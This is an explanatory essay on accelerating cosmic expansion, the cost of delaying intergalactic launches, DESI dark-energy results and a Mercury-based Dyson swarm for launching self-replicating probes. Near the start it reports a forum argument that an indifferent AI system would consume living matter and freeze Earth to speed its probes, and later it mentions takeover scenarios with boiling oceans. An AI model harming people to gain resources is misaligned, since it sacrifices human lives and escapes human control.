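# Cosmic expansion as a reason for haste, and the early use of Earth's and the Sun's resources

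## Why galaxies go out of reach

The universe is expanding, and most cosmologists think that the expansion is speeding up. If it keeps speeding up, there is a distance beyond which nothing that leaves Earth can ever arrive, and every year a few more galaxies pass it. Some people who write about the far future of civilisation take this as a reason for haste. Their reasoning starts among distant galaxies and ends rather close to home:

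1. Galaxies are going out of reach all the time, so a civilisation that wants as many of them as possible should launch its spacecraft early.
2. Launching early, at a large fraction of the speed of light and towards a very large number of targets, takes enormous power.
3. The Sun is the obvious source of that power, and the planets are the obvious source of material for machines to collect it.
4. Humans depend on the same Sun and live on one of those planets.

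The civilisation could be human, or it could consist of AI successors, meaning AI systems that take over from humans the direction of Earth-originating civilisation. The forum essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI system truly indifferent to people would burn living matter for fuel, because the extra energy could speed up its probes or their design, letting it reach some galaxies it would otherwise miss. The system would also surround the Sun with collectors or tear it apart, and Earth would freeze. The number of galaxies at stake matters a good deal, and the essay gives no figure for it, but the claim that galaxies go out of reach is ordinary cosmology.

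### Expansion and its acceleration

Distant galaxies are receding from ours, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Cosmologists explain this by the expansion of the space between galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a paper on how much of the universe anyone could ever observe or affect, compares the galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. If we trace the expansion backwards, everything converges about 13.8 billion years ago, at the Big Bang.

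Gravity pulls matter together, and for roughly the first seven and a half billion years it slowed the expansion of the universe. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion has since sped up. They studied Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can work out and whose apparent brightness therefore gives their distance. The remote ones looked too dim for a universe whose expansion was slowing. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists two other kinds of evidence: the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a characteristic spacing in the distribution of galaxies that astronomers use to measure distances.

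Nobody knows what causes the acceleration. The name for the unknown cause is dark energy, and it makes up about 68 per cent of the content of the universe according to the standard model of cosmology, as Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports. That model treats dark energy as a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of empty space, the "cosmological constant". Its effect shows up in the equation for the expansion rate. Write *a* for the size of space relative to today, *H* for the rate of expansion and *H*₀ for its present value. In round numbers, and leaving out radiation, which hardly counts any more,

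*H*² = *H*₀² × (0.3/*a*³ + 0.7).

The expansion rate depends on the densities of matter and dark energy. Matter thins out as space grows, falling to an eighth of its density when lengths double, while dark energy stays at the same density. Eventually only dark energy contributes, so the percentage rate of growth becomes constant and space expands exponentially. Ord puts the eventual pace at one doubling of all large distances every 12 billion years.

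### A runner on a stretching track

Traveling to a distant galaxy is like running toward a flag fixed to a rubber track while the whole track stretches. The runner keeps a constant speed relative to the rubber underfoot.

A runner heading for a flag on an evenly stretching track will always reach it if the track grows by the same number of metres every minute, though it may take a very long time. Each new metre is a smaller share of the lengthening track, and the stretching behind the runner carries him forward. If the track instead doubles in length every few minutes, he may never get there. In each doubling period he covers half as much of the original track as in the period before, and these distances add up to a finite total. He can never reach a flag beyond that total. Roughly speaking, then, galaxies go out of reach only if the expansion keeps accelerating.

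Suppose the runner is a beam of light that leaves Earth today and, for simplicity, that cosmic distances double every 12 billion years from now on. Measured on a map of the universe as it is today, the light crosses about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on, approaching a total of about 17.3 billion. Ord's value, from the full equation, is 16.5 billion light years. It is somewhat lower because space is now growing about a fifth faster, in percentage terms, than it eventually will.

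Distances on today's map are comoving distances, which factor out the expansion of space, so most galaxies keep a nearly fixed position while the real gaps between them widen. The limit of 16.5 billion light years is the cosmological event horizon. Ord noticed that the region inside it had no official name and proposed "the affectable universe", meaning everything that a signal or craft leaving now at the speed of light could ever reach. Its radius shrinks by about a light year each year, which by his count puts around three more galaxies out of reach.

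The runner analogy is misleading in part because a track has a starting line, while the expansion has no centre. An observer in any other galaxy would also see galaxies receding in every direction, and her horizon would be the same size as ours.

A distant galaxy is more or less at rest in its own neighbourhood. It never overtakes a beam of light there, so it can recede from us faster than light without violating relativity. The picture can wrongly suggest that galaxies are moving through space and therefore cannot outpace light. Davis and Lineweaver's *Expanding Confusion* collects examples of this mistake from textbooks and the professional literature. Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away already recede from us faster than light. Those between 14.4 and 16.5 billion light years away are still reachable, because the expansion behind a light beam carries it along, just as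 the rubber carries the runner.

A coasting spacecraft gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes. In *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how a civilisation might send probes to every reachable galaxy, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that a probe launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach galaxies now about 13 billion light years away. At half the speed of light, the limit would be only about 4 billion light years. The affectable universe is therefore an upper limit, and how far short of it a real spacecraft would fall depends on its speed.

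### Visible but unreachable

Astronomers can see much further than anyone can travel. The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to arrive since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable one.

A galaxy can be visible yet unreachable because the light we see left it long ago, when it was closer, whereas a journey to it has yet to begin. Davis and Lineweaver calculate that galaxies now crossing the event horizon have a redshift of about 1.8, which means that their light arrives stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. The light now reaching Earth from such a galaxy left about ten billion years ago, when the galaxy was some six billion light years away. The galaxy is now 16.5 billion light years away. Light that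 leaves here now will never reach it, and by symmetry light that leaves the galaxy now will never reach us.

An observer on Earth never sees a galaxy cross the horizon. The galaxy's image grows dimmer and redder, and events in it appear to run slower and slower as they approach the moment of crossing. Some galaxies crossed before Earth existed. Ord gives the example of one at about 31 billion light years, which left the region that anyone here could affect when the universe was 4.1 billion years old.

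The limit is tighter for anyone who wants to hear back. A probe that travels more than half the radius of the affectable universe can never return, even at the speed of light, and its messages can't reach Earth either. Most of the volume lies beyond that distance, and any settlements there would be permanently out of touch with Earth.

### What stays within reach

The rubber track is also inaccurate because rubber stretches everything drawn on it. Expanding space does not enlarge an atom, a planet or a galaxy, because other forces hold them together. Ord compares them to two weights joined by a strong spring and resting on a rubber sheet. Stretching the sheet, however far, leaves the weights about the same distance apart.

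The same is true of groups of galaxies close enough together for gravity to overcome the expansion. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has 55 members on Ord's count, including the Andromeda galaxy. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated the future of this neighbourhood assuming that dark energy stays constant. In their simulation, the Local Group holds together, and the Milky Way and Andromeda merge. Even the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies at about 50 million light years, drifts away and eventually leaves the horizon. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* finds that a region stays bound only if its density today exceeds the cosmic average by more than about 17.6 times that average. Each such region ends up as the only structure within its own horizon.

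A civilisation that never hurries can still reach the Local Group, with its hundreds of billions of stars. It gradually loses access to other groups of galaxies, the most distant first. Ord estimates that the last of them will remain reachable for around 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe.

### If the acceleration does not last

All these limits assume that dark energy is constant, and the evidence for that has become less convincing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping tens of millions of galaxies, has reported signs that dark energy is weakening. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports a preference for changing dark energy of between 3 and 3.5σ when DESI's map is combined with data on supernovae and radiation from the early universe. A 3σ result, which chance alone would produce about once in 370 tries, is suggestive but well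 below the 5σ that physicists usually require before they claim a discovery. Li and colleagues call the case "far from conclusive", since its strength depends on the choice of supernova sample and the formula assumed for the change. Schilling quotes two senior cosmologists who draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

Son, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a more radical claim in *Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II*. They argue that the brightness of Type Ia supernovae depends on the age of the stars that exploded, and that correcting for age shows the expansion is not accelerating at present. *Still Accelerating* (2026) replies that standard analyses already remove any such effect and that the claimed age gap between near and distant supernovae is three to five times too large. *Still non-accelerating* (2026) defends the correction, and the dispute remains unresolved.

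The case for haste depends less on the present rate than on what happens over the next hundred billion years, which no measurement settles. If dark energy weakened but still drove acceleration for ever, a horizon would most likely remain, only further out. If the acceleration stopped for good but space kept growing, there would be no event horizon, and a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy. If the expansion reversed, the universe's collapse would set its own deadline. Ord says that a universe without accelerating expansion would need a fresh analysis. He and everyone else in this debate still take constant dark energy as their working assumption, but that assumption deserves less confidence than it had when he wrote.

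### The machinery of an early launch

Nobody has built any of the machines that the rest of the argument requires. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They ask what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build, without claiming to know how to build it.

The craft would be self-replicating probes. Each would land on an asteroid or planet at its destination and use the material there to build copies of itself and launchers to send them on. A civilisation would then need to deliver only one small working probe to each galaxy, rather than a fleet.

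Power for the launch would come from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and capture much or all of its light. When the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960, readers thought he meant a solid shell. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) recounts how he corrected them, calling a shell "mechanically impossible". The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, very roughly twenty trillion times what humanity now uses. No swarm has been confirmed around any other star. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) reports on observations of two stars that had looked like candidates because of an odd glow. Radio signals near several such stars suggest that the glow comes from unrelated background objects.

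Collectors on that scale need a planet's worth of raw material. Planetary disassembly means mining a planet until most of its mass is in space as building material. Armstrong and Sandberg choose Mercury, which is close to the Sun and has no inhabitants.

The work could start small because the first collectors would supply energy for making more, as *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) explains. How fast the industry grows depends on its doubling time, the time it takes to double its capacity. Thirty doublings multiply capacity about a billionfold, which takes thirty years if each doubling takes a year, or two and a half years if each takes a month.

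A machine also turns the energy it uses into waste heat, and it must radiate that heat away or get hotter. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calculates that factories running on the Sun's whole output at 255 kelvin (about −18°C) would need a radiating surface as large as a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. Industry on a planet can radiate heat only from the planet's surface, which warms as the industry grows. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a forum post on how people might die if AI systems seized control, mentions boiling oceans as one possible result of industrial expansion.

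## How much of the universe a delay loses

A civilisation saves time if it builds its swarm in a hurry or lets its factories overheat a planet. The value of that time depends on how much of the universe would go out of reach during a delay. Ord worked this out, and the central calculation needs only school geometry.

### A year's delay

The radius of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year a year, so a year's delay costs a thin outer shell. Volume goes as the cube of the radius, so when the radius shrinks by a tiny fraction, the volume shrinks by three times that fraction:

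relative loss per year = 3 × 1/(16.5 billion) = 1/(5.5 billion).

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. One second is about the same fraction of 174 years.

The loss sounds much worse in absolute terms. Ord starts from an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies in every cube a million light years on a side, which gives about 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. He rounds this to 20 billion because the count is so uncertain. Losing one part in 5.5 billion of them each year means losing about three galaxies. He puts the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³, which implies a loss of about 6,000 to nearly 600,000 stars a second. His own description, "thousands of stars every second", matches the low end of that range.

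If astronomers discover that faint galaxies are much more common than they thought, the absolute loss goes up but the relative loss stays the same, because the number of galaxies rises by the same proportion in the shell and in the rest of the sphere.

These figures are averages. Galaxies in a bound group go out of reach at more or less the same time, so losses come in clumps, and a short delay will most likely lose nothing. At three galaxies a year, a one-day delay has less than a 1% chance of losing any, but if one is lost, others in its group may be lost too.

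In the table below, the figures for delays of up to 31 years (roughly a billion seconds) follow from the yearly rate. The percentages for delays of a million years or more are Ord's, and he rounds them heavily.

| Delay | Share of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 part in 170 quadrillion | one ten-millionth |
| 1 day | 1 part in 2 trillion | about a hundredth |
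| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion | about a quarter |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| 31 years | 1 part in 180 million | about 100 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 30 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | 300 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 3 to 4 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | about 14 billion |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but 55 |

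For short waits, the loss is proportional to the wait. Over billions of years, each additional year of waiting loses less. The reachable sphere is smaller by then, so each light year off its radius removes less volume. Measured in today's distances, the radius also shrinks more slowly, by only half a light year per year once cosmic distances have doubled.

Ord asks whether there is "cause to rush" and answers, "Not really." He thinks the relative figure is what matters for most purposes, which is a judgement about value, not cosmology. His calculations also leave out the starlight that goes unused while a civilisation waits.

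### Speed against delay

Real spacecraft are slower than light. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction *f* of light speed gets *f* times as far as light would, so it can reach *f*³ times the volume. That is an eighth of the volume at half the speed of light and a thousandth at a tenth. A civilisation limited to half the speed of light loses seven-eighths of the affectable universe, which is more than it would lose by waiting ten billion years and then launching at nearly the speed of light.

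The relative loss from delay hardly depends on speed. After a short delay of *t* years, a craft travelling at a fraction *f* of the speed of light has a range of *f* × (16.5 billion − *t*) light years instead of *f* × 16.5 billion. Dividing the first range by the second gives the share that remains, and *f* cancels. The absolute loss is smaller at lower speeds. At half the speed of light, the civilisation loses a galaxy every two and a half years, and at a tenth, one every three centuries.

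Ord finds that this holds between about 2 and 100 per cent of light speed. A craft slower than 2 per cent has a range of less than about 300 million light years, and on that scale galaxies are spread too unevenly for volume to be a good guide to their number. A craft slower than about 0.2 per cent can't escape the Milky Way.

Ord imagines a craft that keeps up its speed by making many shorter trips and accelerating again at the start of each. Launching once and coasting shortens the range but makes little difference to the share of the reachable universe lost to delay. For a slow coasting craft, the expansion equation with constant dark energy gives a loss of about 1 part in 6 billion for each year of delay.

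A small fractional gain in speed raises the reachable volume by three times that fraction, while a year's delay lowers the volume by 3 parts in 16.5 billion. A speed gain of 1 part in 16.5 billion therefore makes up for a year's delay. For a craft near the speed of light, that is about 2 centimetres per second.

Ord says that a year's delay would be worth it for a speed gain of even 1 part in 5 billion. This is true, but a smaller gain would be enough, since that one would add about three times as much volume as the delay loses. His figure is closer to the break-even point for two other improvements he mentions, a better chance of surviving until the launch and a better quality of whatever the civilisation does in each galaxy. Those improvements increase the value of the outcome only in proportion, whereas a speed gain extends the civilisation's reach in all three dimensions.

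By the standard formula for relativistic kinetic energy, making a craft faster by 1 part in 16.5 billion takes about 0.15 parts in a billion more energy at half the speed of light. At 99 per cent of light speed, it takes about 3.5 parts in a billion more, because kinetic energy rises steeply near the speed of light.

A civilisation whose craft already travel at 99 per cent of light speed can make them only about one per cent faster. That gain would still make up for a wait of some 165 million years, but the civilisation can make it only once, and waiting achieves nothing unless something improves in the meantime. The comparison also assumes that the civilisation must choose between launching now and launching later, when it could perhaps launch some craft now and send faster ones after them. The case for waiting is stronger where an early launch would use up something scarce or carry a risk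 that more preparation would reduce.

### If dark energy is not constant

All these estimates assume that dark energy stays constant for a very long time. Even at the speed of light, a traveller would need 30 billion years to get to the nearer half of the reachable galaxies, and Ord estimates that getting to 99 per cent of them would take 100 billion years.

Under the heading "What if ΛCDM is wrong?" (ΛCDM is shorthand for the standard model of cosmology), Ord sorts the alternatives by a number called *w*. This is the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, and it determines how the density changes as space grows:

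density of dark energy ∝ *a*^(−3(1 + *w*)).

If *w* is −1, the exponent is zero and the density never changes, as in the standard model. If *w* is a little above −1, dark energy slowly thins out as space expands. If *w* is below −1, dark energy becomes denser.

When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10 per cent of −1. The next table shows the effect of an error of that size, assuming *w* is constant. The figures come from solving the expansion equation for each case, with matter at 30 per cent of the total energy density today and the same density of galaxies throughout.

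| *w* | Dark energy in future | Radius of the affectable universe (billion light years) | Relative loss per year | Galaxies lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | weakens slowly | 19.4 | 1 part in 6.5 billion | 4.3 |
| −1 | constant | 16.5 | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3.1 |
| −1.1 | strengthens | 14.3 | 1 part in 4.8 billion | 2.3 |

Weaker dark energy leaves more galaxies within reach and slightly reduces the share of them lost with each year of delay. The number lost increases, however, because the reachable region is a larger sphere with a larger surface. Each year of delay therefore matters more to someone who cares about the absolute number of galaxies lost.

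Further from −1, the picture changes altogether. The dividing line on the weak side is *w* = −1/3. Above it, dark energy no longer speeds up the expansion, and the limit on travel disappears. The horizon's distance on today's map is the sum of all the stretches that light will cross from now on, or

*R* = ∫ *c* d*t*/*a*, from now to the end of time.

*Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026), which tests an unusual theory of dark energy, uses the same definition. The sum is finite only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

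A civilisation that starts late might still lose something in a universe without a horizon. Ord points out that the traveller would reach most places so late that ordinary matter may have decayed. Other civilisations, however rare, would also be spreading out, and their territories would eventually meet. A civilisation that delayed could then lose territory to its neighbours, though nobody can say how much without knowing how far away they are.

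If *w* is fixed at any value below −1, the universe ends in a Big Rip. Dark energy grows until it pulls apart galaxies, then planets, and finally atoms, and distances become infinite within a finite time. With *w* at −1.1, this would happen in roughly 115 billion years. Ord says that an ambitious civilisation would have to be less patient in such a universe. In the table, however, the loss from each year of delay rises only from one part in 5.5 billion to one in 4.8 billion.

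### What DESI has found

Most of the recent evidence that *w* is changing comes from DESI, an instrument on a four-metre telescope in Arizona. Each of its 5,000 robotic fibres collects the light of one galaxy or quasar (the very bright core of a distant galaxy), and the stretching of that light shows how far away the object is. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) explains that sound waves in the hot young universe left a faint pattern in how galaxies are spaced. As a result, slightly more pairs of galaxies lie about 490 million light years apart than chance would produce. DESI measures how large that spacing looks at different distances, which shows how space has grown over the past 11 billion years.

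Cosmologists then compare two models. In one, *w* is always −1. In the other, *w* changes in a straight line as space grows:

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*).

Here *w*₀ is the value today, and *w*ₐ sets how fast it drifts. Adding two adjustable numbers always improves a fit somewhat, so the significance of the improvement depends on how often chance alone would produce one this large.

DESI's map alone gives only about 2σ, according to *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025), which is weak evidence. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports 3.1σ when DESI's second data release, of March 2025, is combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe. Adding supernovae changes this to 2.8σ with the Pantheon+ catalogue, 3.8σ with Union3 and 4.2σ with the Dark Energy Survey's. The corresponding figures from the first release were 2.5, 3.5 and 3.9σ, according to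 *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026). So the preference grew a little with the second release, which mapped more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. A real effect would produce that growth, but so might an error that stays in the supernova catalogues from one analysis to the next.

The latest DESI result weakens the evidence for changing dark energy. *DESI DR2 Results IV* uses the Lyman-alpha forest, a series of dark lines that hydrogen gas leaves in the light of distant quasars. The team compared the pattern of gas along the line of sight with the pattern across it. Any mismatch shows that the assumed expansion history is wrong. This method was twice as precise as the ruler alone on the same data. It slightly reduced the disagreement between DESI and the early-universe radiation, from 2.4σ to 2.2σ. The preference for changing dark energy is now 2.7σ without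 supernovae and 3.2σ with them.

The signal doesn't seem to come from the way DESI sorts its galaxies. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) treated the different kinds of galaxy as one sample, then also changed how that sample was divided by distance. The signal was 3.2σ with the original method and 3.4σ and 3.3σ with the two alternatives.

Errors in the supernova data are a more serious worry. Astronomers correct a supernova's brightness for the mass of its host galaxy, so an error in the mass causes an error in the distance. If the error differs between near and far galaxies, it can look like a change in dark energy. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) measured the masses again for a combined catalogue. Its values largely agree with those of the Dark Energy Survey, but the Pantheon+ masses are lower than the new ones for nearby galaxies and higher for distant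 ones. This is a problem for anyone who prefers Pantheon+ because it gives the weakest signal of a change in dark energy.

Another objection is that the datasets may be inconsistent with each other. In an expanding universe, the ratio between an object's distance as judged by its brightness and its distance as judged by its apparent size depends only on redshift. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee tested this with supernovae from Pantheon+ and DESI's ruler, as takoekino.pro's *Космологи усомнились в признаках меняющейся темной энергии* reports in Russian. The measured ratio departed from the expected one by an amount that changed with redshift, which suggests an error in at least one of the datasets. When they allowed for this drift, constant dark energy fitted the data again. Their test doesn't show which dataset is wrong, and because it used Pantheon+, it has less bearing on the combinations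 with the strongest signals.

Schilling quotes two cosmologists who disagree. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced", and George Efstathiou of Cambridge is not. Efstathiou says that the DESI team claims only a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fluke, and that he is even more confident that its interpretation is wrong. Those odds cover only random noise, so he could accept them and still think that a systematic error affects the data. Odds of 1 in 50,000 correspond to a bit more than 4σ, which is in line with the strongest of the March 2025 combinations and well above the 3.2σ of the latest result.

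Other projects may help test whether dark energy is weakening. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the standard model either, though this doesn't by itself show that dark energy is weakening. DESI's analysis of its full five years of data, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, is due in 2027, according to volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

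### From a fit to a forecast

Suppose the signal is real and the formula for *w* also holds in the future. *DESI Dark Secrets* takes *w*₀ ≈ −0.7 and *w*ₐ ≈ −1 as typical of the combined data. With those values, *w* started near −1.7, is −0.7 today, and keeps rising for ever. According to the expansion equation, the acceleration would then end in about four billion years, when cosmic distances are about a quarter larger than now. Dark energy would almost vanish after that, and no galaxy would go permanently out of reach.

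Hardly anyone takes that forecast literally. The straight line is a convenient summary of the past, and no physical theory requires dark energy to follow it into the future. *ΛCDM* (2025) calls the behaviour surprising and notes that, if the fit were right, we would be living at a very special time, shortly after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared. *DESI Dark Secrets* finds more physically motivated models that imitate the same expansion history without the odd behaviour in the far future. Theories that fit everything DESI has measured can therefore still differ on whether there is a horizon.

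*Interpreting DESI's evidence for evolving dark energy* (2024) points out that the fit also relies on a coincidence. In the fit, dark energy reaches its greatest density and starts to fall within the period of cosmic history that the surveys can test. At earlier times there was too little dark energy to have any visible effect, and the nearby universe, which shows more recent times, contains too little space to survey. When the DESI team's first analysis held *w* at a single fixed value, the results agreed with −1. The coincidence doesn't refute the fit, but it is a reason to want more than 3σ.

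Weakening dark energy would therefore extend the deadline or remove it, unless the expansion later reversed. Schilling describes the resulting collapse, or Big Crunch, as a remote possibility in which dark energy fades and gravity takes over. In a universe as nearly flat as ours appears to be, however, collapse would require the dark-energy term in the expansion equation to become negative, not just fade.

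In DESI's fit, dark energy grew denser in the distant past but is now becoming less dense. If it were strengthening instead, the limit would move closer.

A collapse or a Big Rip would restore a deadline, but the calculation for a year's delay would be the same as before. The reachable radius, whatever sets it, currently shrinks by one light year a year, so the fraction of the reachable volume lost is 3 divided by that radius in light years. For a year's delay to lose even one part in a million, the radius would have to be 3 million light years, not much farther than the Andromeda galaxy, and space would have to collapse or tear apart within a few million years. Nothing in the DESI data suggests that this will happen.

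## How a swarm built from Mercury would power the launch

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm would take about three decades, and that the launch would then use about six hours of the Sun's output. Each year of preparation delays the launch and so loses one part in 5.5 billion of the affectable universe.

The engineering figures come from the preprint of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, dated 12 March 2013. They published the paper in *Acta Astronautica* the same year. In the abstract of that version, they reach the same conclusion but add the condition "given certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation".

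The preprint assumes that people will eventually be able to build anything that nature can, including things that copy themselves, and to automate any task they can perform. Without that automation, there would not be enough people to do the work. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) is much more cautious. It describes a factory that astronauts guide and closely monitor, and expects a fully robotic one only from a civilisation that already has a Dyson sphere. If that order is right, fully robotic factories would come too late to build the swarm.

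### Why Mercury

Sunlight at Mercury is six to seven times as strong as at Earth, and collectors made there could stay at about the same distance from the Sun. The planet is about 70 per cent metal, mostly iron, and 30 per cent silicate rock. Its gravity is weak, so a kilogram needs only about nine megajoules, or 2.5 kilowatt-hours, to escape it.

Mercury also has enough material for the mirrors. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread evenly over that sphere, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a real mirror to be a much thinner film, about a thousandth of a millimetre, stretched over stiff struts. The mirrors would concentrate light on heat engines, perhaps combined with solar cells, and these would beam power to wherever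 the project needed it.

### The loop

The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels run mining machines and mass drivers, electromagnetic catapults that throw the mined material into space. Factories in space turn the material into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury so that the machines can mine faster.

The preprint puts numbers on each step:

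- A third of the sunlight that falls on a collector arrives at Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet. The rest goes into breaking up and reprocessing rock, or is simply lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

With these inputs, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. Since the last load still needs five years of processing, the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

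Lifting the material takes very little of that time. Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 1.3 hours. Even if only a thirtieth of the sunlight went into lifting, as the preprint assumes, a complete swarm could lift the whole planet in about 40 hours. The decades are spent growing the swarm from one square kilometre of panels to a size that can supply such power, which takes about 55 doublings.

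On the same numbers, the swarm's growth is limited by the time it takes to make collectors. A square metre of collector supplies enough energy in less than three days to lift the material for another square metre off Mercury, but turning that material into a collector takes five years.

### What sets the date

The preprint gives no equations for the loop. Rebuilding it from the stated assumptions gives about 35 years instead of 31, so the original model must differ in some detail. The rebuilt version is still good enough to show which inputs matter. The first row below uses the preprint's inputs, and each other row changes one of them.

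| Change | Doubling time once growth is steady | Years until the last of Mercury leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 35 |
| Processing takes 1 year | 2.3 months | 10 |
| Processing takes 10 years | 15 months | 62 |
| Collectors half as efficient | 9.6 months | 40 |
| Collectors a tenth as efficient | 13.5 months | 59 |
| First array a thousand times larger | 8.5 months | 28 |

Making the collectors ten times less efficient adds less than 25 years, while cutting the processing time to one year saves 25 years. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works, which is about right for efficiency. Processing time matters more, though the slowest row finishes only 27 years after the first. That delay would lose one part in 200 million of the affectable universe.

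A very slow replicator would change the schedule more. The preprint mentions a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, working out every stage of copying on conservative assumptions. The probe would weigh 500 tonnes without its rocket and would need 500 years to make a copy, largely because it would gather fuel slowly. Fifty-five doublings at that pace would take nearly 28,000 years, a relative loss of one part in 200,000.

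Rational Animations' *Let's take over the universe in three easy steps*, the script of a video based on the preprint, points out that the project stalls if each round of collectors requires more energy than the last. The machines must also be able to make nearly all of their own parts from what they find. In Muehlhauser's (2014) interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg listed better designs for such machines and firmer numbers for their starting size and copying time as the next things to study. He called NASA's lunar factory study, the classic work on the subject, "ancient". So the inputs that most affect the date are also among the least studied.

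Other designs are slower in the early stages. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* has the first spacecraft spend four years setting up on Mars, and its swarm produces enough power to supply Earth after about fifty years. The rebuilt Mercury loop passes that level in about eleven. Earth's demand is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so both schemes would still have most of their growth ahead of them at that point.

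### Launching the probes

A rocket has to accelerate its own fuel, so it is an inefficient way to reach a large fraction of the speed of light. The preprint therefore suggests launching the probe from a stationary coilgun, a long row of electromagnetic coils that switch on one after another and pull the probe along without touching it. A coilgun can in theory convert nearly all of its electrical energy into the probe's kinetic energy, but the preprint assumes 50% efficiency.

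Each probe goes straight to its target galaxy, because hopping from star to star would take longer and launching toward a distant galaxy takes no more energy than launching toward a near one. On arrival, the probe builds a swarm of its own and launches a second wave to the stars around it.

The replicator is the part that has to arrive, and the preprint puts its mass at 30 grams, including its computer and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg considered this reasonable because the smallest acorn weighs a gram and can grow into a large solar-powered factory for more acorns. They take Freitas's 500 tonnes as the upper limit on the mass.

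Most of the launch mass is fuel for slowing down, since nobody will be waiting at the other end with a coilgun. The relativistic rocket equation gives the required starting mass:

starting mass = final mass × exp[artanh(*v*/*c*) ÷ (*u*/*c*)].

Here *v* is the speed the probe must lose, *u* is the rocket's exhaust speed, and *c* is the speed of light. The preprint's fusion rocket has an exhaust speed of about 8.4 per cent of light speed. At that exhaust speed, a craft needs a mass of 13.6 tonnes to bring 30 grams to a stop from 80 per cent of light speed. The preprint rounds this up to 15 tonnes.

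The next table gives the preprint's four cases, with distances converted to light years. The launch times assume that a complete swarm's entire output powers the launch.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Range (billion light years) | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
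| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies. The last row is somewhat idealised, because a probe without a rocket can stop only where the expansion of space has already slowed it almost to a stop. Such a probe suits the most distant galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest rockets for the nearer ones.

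The well-known figure of six hours of sunlight is for the fusion case, which takes the most energy and reaches fewer than a fifth as many galaxies as the antimatter case. Rational Animations pairs it with the antimatter case's galaxy count when it promises as many as four billion galaxies for six hours of sunlight. The six hours allow for losses. The swarm passes on a third of the sunlight and the launcher passes on half of that, so the probes receive about one hour of the Sun's output. All 1.5 billion fusion probes together have less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass.

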